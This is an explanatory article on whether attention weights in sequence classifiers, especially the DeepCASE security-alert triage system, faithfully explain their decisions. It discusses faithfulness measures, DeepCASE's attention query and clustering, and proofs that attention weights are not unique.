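# Whether attention weights correctly explain sequence classifiers, and how expert raters can check them

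## Attention weights and the two meanings of a correct explanation

A sequence classifier is a machine-learning model that reads an ordered series of items, such as the words of a review or the security alerts from a computer, and assigns a label. Many contain an attention mechanism, which gives each item a non-negative weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Software often displays these weights to users as the reason for the label, for example that a review is negative because of one word, or that an alert is dangerous because of three earlier ones. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether users should believe such a display, partly because "correct" has two meanings. An explanation can be correct about what the model did, or it can match what an expert would have pointed to, and it can easily do one without the other.

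### Reviews, alerts and the people who read them

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) discusses a model that reads a film review and outputs a number between 0 (negative) and 1 (positive). One reviewer wonders after 15 minutes whether to leave the theatre or sleep, but stays and ends up calling the film a waste of time. The model outputs 0.01 for this review and places a large attention weight on "waste".

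The order and combination of items matter even more for security alerts. *DeepCASE*, by van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, presents an alert classifier of that name and describes an attacker who emails a link to a website that installs malicious software. Detection tools might raise four alerts on the victim's machine: a link to a recently registered domain, a download with a self-signed certificate (the site vouches for its own identity), a packed executable (a program compressed in a way that makes it hard to inspect), and beaconing (regular contact with an outside server). Each alert could have an innocent cause: a startup launching its website, a developer who has not yet set up the certificate on a test server, a vendor compressing its software, or an application checking for updates. Only the four together look like an attack. A classifier that judges the beaconing alert therefore also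 needs its context, the earlier alerts on the same machine.

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks and deals with these alerts. Detection tools send their alerts to a central system, and analysts decide whether each one deserves investigation or is false. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) defines this task as alert triage. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of staff: tier 1 does the first triage, tier 2 investigates and escalates incidents, and tier 3 hunts for hidden threats and does forensic work.

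Most alerts that tier 1 analysts read are unrelated to real attacks. Uetz and colleagues counted 15,060 alerts in a week from just six rules of one detection tool in one enterprise network. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from a large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, a million alerts would include about 100 real ones, and even a fairly good classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless alerts would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Analysts who face such volumes start to miss things, a problem called alert fatigue.

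There is a strong case for automating some of the alert triage, and an equally strong case for giving analysts reasons along with the labels. The security operations center (SOC) that worked with Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025) for *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* uses two labels: "Incident" for alerts from successful attacks that staff should escalate, and "Non-Incident" for everything else. If the software highlights the wrong earlier alerts beside an "Incident" label, the analyst begins the investigation in the wrong place. The same mistake beside a "Non-Incident" label may lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack.

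### How attention works

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention because earlier translation networks did badly on long sentences. Those networks had to fit a whole source sentence into one vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length. A network with attention keeps a vector for every source word and computes how much of each vector to use for each word of the translation. A classifier can do the same once per sequence, in three steps.

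First, a small part of the network computes a score $e_j$ for each position $j$. Then a function known as the softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_j$:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \exp(e_k)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of positions. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. Finally the network multiplies the vector $h_j$ at each position by its weight and adds up the results:

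$$c = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \alpha_j h_j$$

The sum $c$ goes on to the output layer, which computes the label.

Suppose a context contains three alerts. To keep the arithmetic short, we represent each alert with a single number $h_j$ instead of a vector. All the numbers below are invented.

| Alert | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Number carried | Weight × number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-signed certificate | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
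| Packed executable | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Beaconing | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Sum | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | 0.74 |

The output layer receives 0.74, and the analyst's display would show two thirds of the attention on beaconing. Each extra point in an alert's score multiplies its weight by about 2.7 relative to the others, so modest differences in score can make the displayed weights lopsided.

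Networks are normally trained without labels for the correct attention weights. In the system of Bahdanau and colleagues, the part that computes the scores learns together with the rest of the network, from a training signal that depends only on the final output. Training therefore favors whatever weights help the network predict well.

### Weights on inputs and weights on hidden states

In the table, each alert's number came from that alert alone. In many networks, the numbers computed for one item also depend on other items. A recurrent network, for example, reads the items in order and keeps a running summary, its hidden state, which it updates at every step from the current item and the previous summary: $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$. When it reaches "waste" in "what a waste of time", the hidden state also contains some information about the words before it. Bahdanau and colleagues ran one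 such network forwards and another backwards and joined their hidden states at each word, so that every vector held information about the whole sentence, but mostly about the nearby words.

This matters a lot for anyone who wants to interpret the weights as reasons. If attention is applied to such hidden states, a large weight at "time" might bring in information from "waste", because the hidden state at each position mixes information from several words.

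A designer can avoid mixing in the vectors by applying the attention weights to the raw inputs. DeepCASE represents each alert as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the slot for that type of alert and 0 everywhere else, and multiplies that vector by the alert's weight. Van Ede and colleagues offer this as their reply to the critics of attention. But this design leaves the mixing in the weights themselves, which DeepCASE computes from a recurrent summary of the whole context. The weight on one alert therefore still depends on all the others.

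A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, stacks many attention layers, each of which runs several attention computations in parallel (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*). From the second layer onwards, the attention weights apply to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed.

### Why people read the weights as reasons

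Hidden states are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. Each item gets one attention weight, and a program can display these weights over the text as a heat map. Kadem and Zheng suggest that the maps also looked a lot like human reading.

Researchers have read attention weights as the importance of words since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights for four translated sentences. In one, the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne" and correctly matched "zone" with "Area", jumping over the two words in between. They wrote that such plots show "which positions in the source sentence were considered more important" for each word of the translation. Earlier in the paper, they had more carefully described a weight as the importance of the vector at a position. That vector summarises a good part of the sentence, so saying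 that it is important is a different claim from saying that the word at its position is important. The plots make the two claims easy to confuse.

Medical researchers quickly adopted the idea. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, built a model of health records that places attention on a patient's past visits and on the clinical variables within each visit, such as diagnoses. They tested it on 14 million visits by 263,000 patients and presented it as accurate and clinically interpretable. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, still describe each weight as a direct indication of its vector's importance relative to the others. Jain and Wallace knew of no formal test of this assumption before their own, which started the 2019 dispute.

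### Faithfulness and expert agreement

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depended on. Expert agreement is how closely the explanation matches what a subject expert considers relevant. The literature usually calls this plausibility, though *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility slightly more broadly, as how convincing an explanation is to people.

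An invented example shows how the two meanings can differ. Engineers record some attacks in a laboratory and merge the recordings with harmless traffic from an office. Every laboratory machine happens to trigger an alert about an outdated update server, and no office machine does. A classifier can score very well by treating the update alert as a sign of an attack. Teuwen and colleagues list this sort of flaw, a spurious correlation, among the known pitfalls of security research. Data from different origins can differ in ways unrelated to attacks, and a classifier that relies on those differences performs better in the test than it will in use.

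An explanation that puts nearly all its weight on the update alert is faithful here. An experienced analyst will reject it, because no one recognises an attack by outdated update servers. But it is also the most useful explanation the engineers could get, because it exposes the flaw.

The same classifier could instead be paired with a separate program that has learned from analysts' notes on past attacks and writes a sentence to explain each decision. For this decision, the program cites a packed executable followed by beaconing. The analyst approves, even though the classifier is still using the update alert. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise argue that training text generators on human-written explanations favours explanations that convince people, without guaranteeing that they are faithful. In their example of the harm, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with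 an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason to be suspicious.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing faithfulness. People who could tell whether the explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions with the explanation is not a valid test either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions that come with meaningful words highlighted, and they would make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection to what the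 model used.

The rule seems right, and it limits what expert ratings can prove. To check DeepCASE's explanations, Teuwen and colleagues asked experts to rate the relevance of each earlier alert from 0 to 1. They then compared the ratings with the model's attention by cosine similarity, a measure of how far two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They call the result the correctness of the explanations, but it measures agreement with experts. If the ratings and the attention differ, the attention may not reflect what the classifier used, or it may accurately reflect that the classifier used something odd. The ratings cannot distinguish between these possibilities. They are still useful because an analyst mostly wants to know which earlier alerts belong to the attack, and expert ratings address that directly.

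Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a critic can always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask researchers to establish how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about faithfulness, still treats measuring it as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and the indirect tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

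### Measuring what an output depends on

Two of these indirect tests come up often in the debate over attention. The more intuitive one is leave-one-out importance, which is how much the model's output changes when one item is deleted. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) developed the general idea for text models by erasing words, phrases or units inside the network. Jain and Wallace measure the change as half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities before and after the deletion. If deleting an alert moves a classifier from 90% "Incident" and 10% "Non-Incident" to 60% and 40%, the alert's importance is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3.

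The three alerts in the table illustrate how this relates to attention. If the weighted sum of 0.74 is treated as the output and the scores of the remaining alerts stay fixed, deleting the beaconing alert lowers the sum by 0.32, to 0.42, because the softmax divides the weight between the other two. Deleting the packed executable raises the sum by 0.08, and deleting the certificate alert raises it by 0.05, because more weight then goes to beaconing. In this instance, the sizes of the changes rank the alerts in the same order as the attention weights but are not proportional to them.

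Leave-one-out can miss the importance of repeated inputs. If a machine raises three beaconing alerts in a row, deleting any one of them may barely change the classifier's output, even though the three together determine the label. Kadem and Zheng describe the same difficulty with redundant parts inside a network.

Gradient importance is how fast the output changes when one input changes very slightly, measured by the size of the derivative. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes it as a first-order approximation of the input's influence. In the table, raising the beaconing alert's number from 0.9 to 1.0 raises the sum by about 0.067, so the gradient is 0.67. This calculation holds the attention weights fixed, as Jain and Wallace do when they compute gradients.

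Gradients take little compute, because one backward pass through the network gives the values for all inputs. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in an input, while an alert is only ever recorded as 0 or 1. If the function is strongly curved, the gradient can be a poor guide to what happens when the alert is removed entirely. Jain and Wallace accept that neither measure is enough to explain a network. They use both because, unlike an attention weight, each has a known meaning.

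## How DeepCASE turns attention into a total for each event

When DeepCASE labels an alert, it can also show the analyst which types of earlier alert received the most attention. Van Ede and colleagues presented the system at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2022. Its Context Builder is a neural network that computes the attention weights. Its Interpreter adds up the weights by type of alert, groups alerts with similar totals into clusters, and applies analysts' labels for those clusters to new alerts. The network is not trained on risk labels, so its attention weights come from a task other than judging risk.

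### Predicting an alert that has already arrived

That task is to predict the type of each alert from the alerts before it. Nobody needs the prediction, because the alert has already arrived by the time the software runs, but van Ede and colleagues want the weights that the network used to make it. In their talk slides, they reason that when the network predicts an alert correctly, the earlier alerts it weighted heavily are probably correlated with that alert. The stream of alerts also contains all the right answers, so the network can train, and keep training on new data, without anyone labelling the data.

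The context of an alert consists of the ten most recent alerts on the same machine, going back at most one day. If there are fewer than ten, "no context" placeholders fill the empty positions at the start. Van Ede and colleagues chose these limits after trying contexts of 1 to 20 alerts and periods of a minute to a week on the first 1% of their data. The exact setting made almost no difference as long as it allowed at least five alerts and at least one day. With all such settings, the network gave a probability of at least 0.2 to the alert that came next in about 95% of cases, so they chose a middle option. They acknowledge that a short window is a weakness when an attack unfolds slowly or when unrelated alerts fill the context.

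The network's encoder first turns each of the ten alerts into a one-hot vector. A recurrent layer called a gated recurrent unit (GRU) then reads the vectors in order and produces a summary of 128 numbers, which is its final hidden state. The encoder discards the earlier hidden states.

DeepCASE's attention decoder computes ten scores from this summary alone, one for each position, and a softmax converts them into the attention weights. In the translation network of Bahdanau and colleagues, by contrast, the score for a position depends directly on the vector at that position. Ndichu and colleagues describe the Context Builder as a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with multi-head attention, but van Ede and colleagues used a GRU and a single set of weights. They had also tried an LSTM and found that it performed about as well but ran slightly slower.

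Finally, an event decoder makes the prediction. If $x_j$ is the one-hot vector of the alert at position $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its attention weight, the predicted probabilities are

$$y = \text{softmax}\left(\text{ReLU}\left(W \sum_{j=1}^{10} \alpha_j x_j + b\right)\right)$$

Training sets the numbers in $W$ and $b$. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, and the softmax produces one probability for each type of alert. The published implementation, DeepCASE's *Source code for context_builder.decoders*, has a second layer of trained weights between the ReLU and the softmax. In both versions, the weighted sum is the event decoder's only input from the context, so the order of the alerts can affect the prediction only by changing the attention weights.

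Van Ede and colleagues train the network with label smoothing, because ordinary training pushes it towards high probabilities even when it has little evidence. If a context occurs only once in the training data, the ordinary loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) keeps falling as the predicted probability of the alert that followed approaches 1. With label smoothing, the target for that alert is 0.9, and the other types share the remaining 0.1 according to how common they are, so the loss rises if the prediction goes above 0.9. This matters because DeepCASE later uses the predicted probability, which van Ede and colleagues call the confidence, to decide whether an attention vector is good enough to use. In their tests, smoothing helped mainly with types of alert that had very few examples.

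### Adding up the weights

The weighted sum in the equation is what DeepCASE calls the total attention per event:

$$v = \sum_{j=1}^{10} \alpha_j x_j$$

Because each $x_j$ is one-hot, the sum $v$ has one entry per type of alert, and each entry is the combined weight of all positions that hold that type. The main dataset contains 291 types, so $v$ has 291 entries, of which at most ten are above zero.

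Van Ede and colleagues give an example with ten alerts. In order, they are four logins to a cryptocurrency mining pool, a BitCoinMiner alert, a BitTorrent alert, beaconing, an alert named FlyStudio, and two more beaconing alerts. Adding up the published weights by type gives these totals:

| Type of alert | Weights | Total attention |
|---|---|---|
| Beaconing activity | 0.2564, 0.3336, 0.3769 | 0.9669 |
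| Login to cryptocurrency mining pool | 0.0048, 0.0048, 0.0047, 0.0047 | 0.0190 |
| BitTorrent | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| FlyStudio | 0.0048 | 0.0048 |
| BitCoinMiner | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Sum | | 1.0000 |

Van Ede and colleagues use the example to show that attention changes how the software groups alerts. With equal weights, the mining-pool logins would total 0.4 and beaconing only 0.3, and the sequence would join a cluster that mixes the two. With attention, it joins a beaconing cluster.

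It is less clear that the totals are a good explanation. A machine that logs in to a mining pool four times and triggers a BitCoinMiner alert is probably running a cryptocurrency miner, which would explain regular contact with an outside server. An analyst could reasonably call those five alerts the most informative in the list, yet together they receive 2.3% of the attention. Earlier beaconing may be the best predictor of the alert that followed, but Van Ede and colleagues do not name that alert, so we cannot tell from this example.

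### The attention query

Van Ede and colleagues accept that attention weights are worth interpreting only if the network predicted the right alert. If it predicted a BitTorrent alert but a beaconing alert arrived, the weights relate to the wrong alert. DeepCASE handles such cases with an "attention query", which searches for weights that would have made the correct alert more probable. Sending all these cases to analysts instead would undo part of the reduction in their workload.

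The query keeps the event decoder fixed and adjusts only the ten attention weights. At each of 100 steps, it computes how the loss for the alert that occurred changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights to lower that loss using Adam, a standard optimisation method.

In an invented example, a machine triggers one alert for visiting a recently registered domain and another for using BitTorrent, and then a beaconing alert arrives. The network puts a weight of 0.1 on the domain and 0.9 on BitTorrent, and the event decoder gives beaconing a probability of 0.12. During the query, the software moves weight to the domain because this raises the probability, ending with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a probability of 0.7. The analyst would then read that the domain received 80% of the attention, although the network put 90% on BitTorrent when it made its own prediction.

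The query therefore changes what the weights mean, because it replaces weights the network computed from the context alone with weights chosen using knowledge of the outcome.

DeepCASE's *Source code for context_builder.context_builder* keeps the new weights whenever they raise the probability of the alert that occurred, even slightly. The Interpreter runs the query on every sequence, so an analyst may see adjusted weights even where the network's original prediction was right.

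The search also moves away from the original weights quickly. From the second step onwards, the code treats the current weights as raw scores and passes them through another softmax. If one of ten alerts had a weight of 1 and the rest had 0, a second softmax would cut the 1 to about 0.23 and raise each of the others to about 0.09. Most of the search therefore starts from a fairly even spread, whatever the original weights were. The remaining steps can make the weights very uneven again, but they do so to fit the alert that occurred.

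To measure the benefit of the query, van Ede and colleagues trained the network on the first month of data and counted how often it gave the alert that actually occurred a confidence of at least 0.2. The share was 86.11% without the query and 92.21% with it. On a second dataset, of system logs from a cluster of more than 200 servers, the share rose from 94.66% to 99.24%.

A confidence of 0.2 is a fairly low threshold for a correct prediction. It is far above chance with 291 types of alert, but another type could still have a probability of 0.7. The query increased the number of alerts for which DeepCASE would use an attention vector, which Van Ede and colleagues present as an improvement in the number of explainable alerts. Nobody checked in this experiment whether the new weights pointed to more relevant alerts.

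### From totals to labels

The Interpreter compares two contexts by their L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between their totals:

$$d(v, w) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} |v_k - w_k|$$

Here $m$ is the number of alert types. Two contexts count as close if the distance between them is at most 0.1. Each context's totals add up to 1, so between two close contexts, at most 0.05 of the attention can shift from some types to others. Van Ede and colleagues preferred this measure to straight-line distance because they found it better at detecting subtle differences between long vectors.

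A context that contains only ten beaconing alerts has a beaconing total of 1, which is 0.0331 more than the beaconing total in the ten-alert example. The other four types in the example add another 0.0331, so the distance between the two contexts is 0.0662. If the same type of alert followed both contexts, DeepCASE would treat them as close neighbours, even though only the machine in the ten-alert example shows signs of cryptocurrency mining.

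The DBSCAN algorithm then forms the clusters. It finds groups of at least five vectors that all lie within the allowed distance of one vector in the group, and it joins overlapping groups into larger clusters. Two members of a large cluster can therefore be more than 0.1 apart if a chain of closer vectors connects them. DeepCASE's Interpreter code runs DBSCAN separately for each type of alert being judged, so a beaconing alert never shares a cluster with, say, a suspicious download.

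An analyst can interpret a cluster from the average attention totals of its members. For example, one alert in the dataset reports an unusual user agent string, the text a program uses to identify itself to a website. Both new harmless software and malware can cause this alert. It occurs about 4,600 times, and DeepCASE sorts these cases into 19 clusters. In a malicious cluster, 43.93% of the attention is on alerts about an unknown cryptocurrency miner and 35.09% is on earlier unusual user agent strings. In a benign cluster, 42.70% is on alerts about an unusual way of setting up encrypted connections and 47.95% is on the "no context" placeholders.

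So placeholders can receive nearly half the attention. Van Ede and colleagues interpret this as a sign that no other alert supports the suspicion of an attack. This is sensible for this cluster, but a large weight is usually taken to mark an alert that the analyst should investigate.

To label the clusters, analysts examine a sample of sequences from each. Van Ede and colleagues use ten. If the sampled sequences have different risk levels, the analysts can inspect the whole cluster or give it the highest level they found. The published code uses the highest level by default. But ten samples can miss a rare attack. For example, if 5 of the 100 sequences in a cluster are attacks, ten random draws miss all 5 about 58% of the time. Van Ede and colleagues calculate that, across the mixed clusters in their data, ten samples reveal the mixture or at least find the highest risk level 84.52% of the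 time. Reaching 95% would take 95 samples per cluster.

In the first month, 1,404 of the 1,642 clusters contained a single risk level. The other 238 contained more than one, but they were bigger on average and held about a third of all clustered sequences. Most of the mixing was between neighbouring levels, such as "low" and "medium", and clusters with one level or two adjacent levels held 98.56% of the sequences. Sequences with similar totals can still differ in risk because the totals leave out some of what distinguishes a more serious alert from a less serious one.

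Once the clusters have labels, DeepCASE can process a new alert by computing the weights, running the attention query, adding up the totals, and finding the nearest stored vector for the same type of alert. If that vector is within 0.1, DeepCASE gives the new alert that vector's label.

DeepCASE can reject an alert and leave it to an analyst for three reasons, according to the *Overview* page of its documentation: the confidence is too low even after the query, the type of alert was absent from the training data, or the nearest known cluster is too far away. During the initial clustering, DeepCASE also leaves out any sequence with too few close neighbours to form a cluster.

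Low confidence accounted for 95.70% of the sequences that DeepCASE could not cluster in the first month, and 97.91% of those left over in later months. The attention query therefore strongly affects how many alerts receive an automatic label.

### What the evaluation measured

The main dataset came from Lastline, a security company where three of the ten authors worked during the research. It contains 10.5 million alerts from 20 international organisations over five months. The data is less varied than it sounds, because one organisation produced about two thirds of the alerts and four fifths of the confirmed attacks.

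Van Ede and colleagues used the first month, with about 2 million alerts, to build and label the clusters. DeepCASE placed 94.46% of these alerts in clusters. Analysts would have to inspect ten samples from each of the 1,642 clusters (16,420 sequences) and about 110,900 sequences outside the clusters. They would inspect about 127,300 in total, 93.64% fewer than if they inspected every alert.

In the remaining months, DeepCASE labelled 86.72% of the alerts automatically. Van Ede and colleagues put the overall reduction in workload at 90.53%, after including the work of inspecting new clusters and rejected alerts. They simulated the analysts using the dataset's existing labels, so this figure is based on the number of sequences to inspect, not on measured working time.

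DeepCASE's automatic labels matched the existing risk levels in 91.47% of cases. Nearly all the errors rated the risk too high, which takes up analysts' time but is safer than missing an attack. DeepCASE rated the risk too low in only 47 of about 6.1 million cases. Of the 12,878 alerts from confirmed attacks that it labelled automatically, it labelled 12,870 as attacks and the other 8 as "high" risk.

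These are strong results for reducing the number of alerts people have to read. Ndichu and colleagues still list DeepCASE in their 2026 survey among the methods for cutting analysts' workload.

### The claim that attention explains

Van Ede and colleagues say their main concept is that "attention can be used to explain relations between security events". In the paper's summary, they go further and write that the context gives valuable insights into why DeepCASE classifies certain alerts as malicious. Both claims are stronger than the reasoning in their slides, where they say only that alerts with high attention are likely to be correlated with the prediction. An alert can help predict the next alert without being a reason to think that the next alert is dangerous.

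The DeepCASE paper cites Jain and Wallace on the dispute over attention. It interprets the criticism as applying to networks such as the language model BERT, which apply attention to complex combinations of inputs. It argues that DeepCASE avoids the problem because its one-hot vectors create a direct mapping between weights and alerts. The equation for the event decoder supports the claim of a direct mapping, but whether such a mapping is enough for a faithful explanation depends on how the network computes and uses the weights.

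Their other argument, that the totals work well for matching and filtering alerts, gives the claim weaker support. Good filtering shows that the totals help to separate alerts with different risk levels, but they can do that even if they depend on something incidental. In the invented case of the outdated update server, a cluster built around the update alert would separate the laboratory attacks from the office traffic almost perfectly, but an analyst would learn nothing from it about how the attack worked.

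To evaluate explainability, van Ede and colleagues measured how much the attention query raised confidence and described some example clusters. They did not have security experts judge the explanations. According to Teuwen and colleagues, who published their own expert ratings three years after the original paper, nobody had previously evaluated whether DeepCASE's explanations were correct.

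## What the equations guarantee and what they leave open

DeepCASE's equations are enough to check, without an experiment, part of the claim that attention explains its decisions. They support one fairly strong guarantee about the attention totals, but a display of those totals can still mislead an analyst in several ways.

### What the totals guarantee

The event decoder receives only the vector of totals, $v$, from the context, so two contexts with the same totals always lead to the same prediction. The clustering step also compares contexts only by their totals, so DeepCASE gives both contexts the same label if the same type of alert follows them.

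A type of alert with a total of zero contributes nothing directly to either step. In the product $Wv$, each total multiplies one column of learned weights, so a total of zero removes that column's contribution. The softmax never produces an exact zero, so only types that are absent from the context have a total of zero. But small totals have small direct effects. In the ten-alert example, BitCoinMiner has a total of 0.0043, and setting that entry to zero would change the distance to any other context by at most 0.0043.

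DeepCASE applies its attention weights to one-hot event vectors, so if the display shows 97% on beaconing, beaconing makes up 97% of the event decoder's input. Models that attend to mixed hidden states offer a weaker guarantee, so van Ede and colleagues have a point when they cite the one-hot vectors in reply to the critics of attention.

### The event decoder's learned weights

A large share of the input can still have a small effect on the output. Suppose a simplified decoder computes one score, and the context has a total of 0.9 on beaconing and 0.1 on a recently registered domain. Training has given beaconing a learned weight of 0.1 and the domain a learned weight of 5:

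| Alert | Total attention | Learned weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaconing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Recently registered domain | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 |

The display would show nine times as much attention on beaconing, although the domain contributes more than five times as much to the score. A learned weight can also be negative, so that the alert lowers the score. Attention weights are never negative, so the display cannot show whether an alert supports the prediction or counts against it.

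DeepCASE's real decoder has a column of learned weights for each type of alert, followed by a ReLU and a softmax. This makes the contributions harder to calculate, but they still depend on both the learned weights and attention.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out the same relationship for a small transformer that classifies text. Their network has one attention layer, whose parallel attention computations are called heads, followed by a linear output layer. With a single head, the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to the vector $z_t$ of the word at position $t$ is

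$$\nabla_{z_t} f = \alpha_t \left[ W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_\ell \left(u_t - \sum_s \alpha_s u_s\right) W_k^\top q \right]$$

Here $u_t = W_v z_t$ is the vector that the attention weights multiply, and $W_\ell$ is the output layer. The network computes its attention scores from $W_k$ and $q$, using vectors of length $d$. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing what the word contributes to the weighted sum. The second is the effect of changing how much attention the word receives.

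Both terms are multiplied by $\alpha_t$, which helps explain why attention and gradients often correlate to some degree. But the expression in brackets differs from word to word and can reverse the direction of the effect.

Lopardo and colleagues also analysed LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words from a text and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in output. For the same network with one head, the LIME coefficient of a word is approximately

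$$\frac{3}{2}\, W_\ell \left(\alpha_t u_t - \alpha_{h,t}\, u_{h,t}\right)$$

where the subscript $h$ refers to the "unknown word" marker that LIME puts in place of a deleted word. If $W_\ell u_t = 0$, the output layer cancels everything the word contributes, and its attention weight drops out of the formula however large it is.

These results rest on fairly narrow assumptions. The network has a single layer and no ReLU, and the LIME formula also assumes long texts in which no word repeats. Lopardo and colleagues found that the formula still matched LIME's actual output well on a review of 99 tokens (words or pieces of words), 71 of them distinct. They conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insight than attention weights alone. This seems right for judging faithfulness, because the output depends on the output layer, which a display of attention leaves out.

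Researchers have also compared attention with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. A player's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the player adds to every possible group of the others. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) reports that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved attention weights cannot be Shapley values. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also showed that "attention flows", which an algorithm computes from the weights across a network's layers, are Shapley values.

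Eggen and colleagues still consider attention useful as part of an explanation. They multiply each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, which approximates the weight's contribution. In the table above, this gives exactly 0.09 and 0.50. Software like DeepCASE could display similar values with little extra work, but they would explain the prediction of the next alert, not the risk label.

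### Alerts that change the other weights

In DeepCASE, an alert that receives no attention can still change the result by changing how much attention the other alerts receive, because the GRU reads the whole context before the attention decoder computes any weights.

Suppose a context contains a port scan, a login and a suspicious download. The network has learned to attend to the login if there was a port scan and to the download if there was not. The rounded weights are therefore 0 on the scan, 1 on the login and 0 on the download. If we replace the scan with a "no context" placeholder, all the weight moves to the download. The analyst would see 0% beside the port scan even though it determines what the event decoder receives.

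The gradient has a separate term for this route. For a simplified score $s = w \cdot \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$, where $w$ holds the learned weights, the gradient with respect to the alert at position $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j} = \alpha_j w + \sum_i (w \cdot x_i)\, \frac{\partial \alpha_i}{\partial x_j}$$

The first term is zero when $\alpha_j$ is zero, but the sum can still be nonzero. In the transformer that Lopardo and colleagues studied, changing an ordinary word changes only that word's own attention score, so its whole effect shrinks with its attention weight. In DeepCASE, changing one alert can change all ten scores, because the attention decoder computes every score from the same summary.

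This also affects the choice of test. Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed when they compute gradients, which removes the sum from the formula. Such a test would give the port scan an importance of zero. Leave-one-out importance would reveal its role, as long as the software computes new attention weights after deleting the scan.

One-hot vectors don't prevent this kind of influence, and we can't determine from the equations how often a trained DeepCASE network relies on it.

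### Different weights with the same output

Adding up the weights by type discards the order of the alerts. A suspicious download followed by beaconing could mean that new malware has started to contact its server, while the reverse order could mean that an already infected machine is fetching more malware. The GRU can produce different weights for the two orders, but if each type's total is the same in both cases, the event decoder and the Interpreter cannot distinguish the two contexts.

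The sum also discards how attention is divided among repeated alerts. In the ten-alert example, the last of the three beaconing alerts has the largest weight. If it had all the beaconing attention and the other two had none, the prediction and the cluster would be the same, so an analyst should not treat it as more important than the first. Showing only the total for each type, as DeepCASE does in its cluster descriptions, avoids this mistake.

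In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) call an attention head's weights identifiable if, for a given input, no other set of weights would produce the same output. They prove that the weights are not identifiable when the sequence is long enough.

The three alerts from the introductory table illustrate the idea:

| Alert | Number carried | Original weight | Alternative weight |
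|---|---|---|---|
| Self-signed certificate | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Packed executable | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Beaconing | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Both sets of weights add up to 1 and give the output layer the same number, but the packed executable ranks second in importance among the alerts in one display and last in the other.

The proof extends this example to vectors. A head whose vectors effectively have $d_v$ dimensions combines at most $d_v$ linearly independent vectors. If the sequence has $n > d_v$ positions, the weights can change in at least $n - d_v$ independent ways without changing the output. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 removes at most one of these. The weights must also stay non-negative, but a softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough change is always possible. The argument can fail when a single position has practically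 all the weight.

The attention heads in the language model BERT have 64 dimensions, so for a sequence of 128 tokens, there are at least 63 independent ways to change a head's attention weights without affecting its output.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect, and called the remainder effective attention. In passages from Wikipedia, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention for sequences of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged from it as sequences got longer. For example, the middle layers of BERT place a lot of attention on the marker that separates pieces of text, but this peak disappeared from the effective attention. Effective attention can contain negative numbers, so a display can no longer present it as percentages of a whole. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes another correction, which keeps the weights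 unique and also makes them non-negative and sum to 1.

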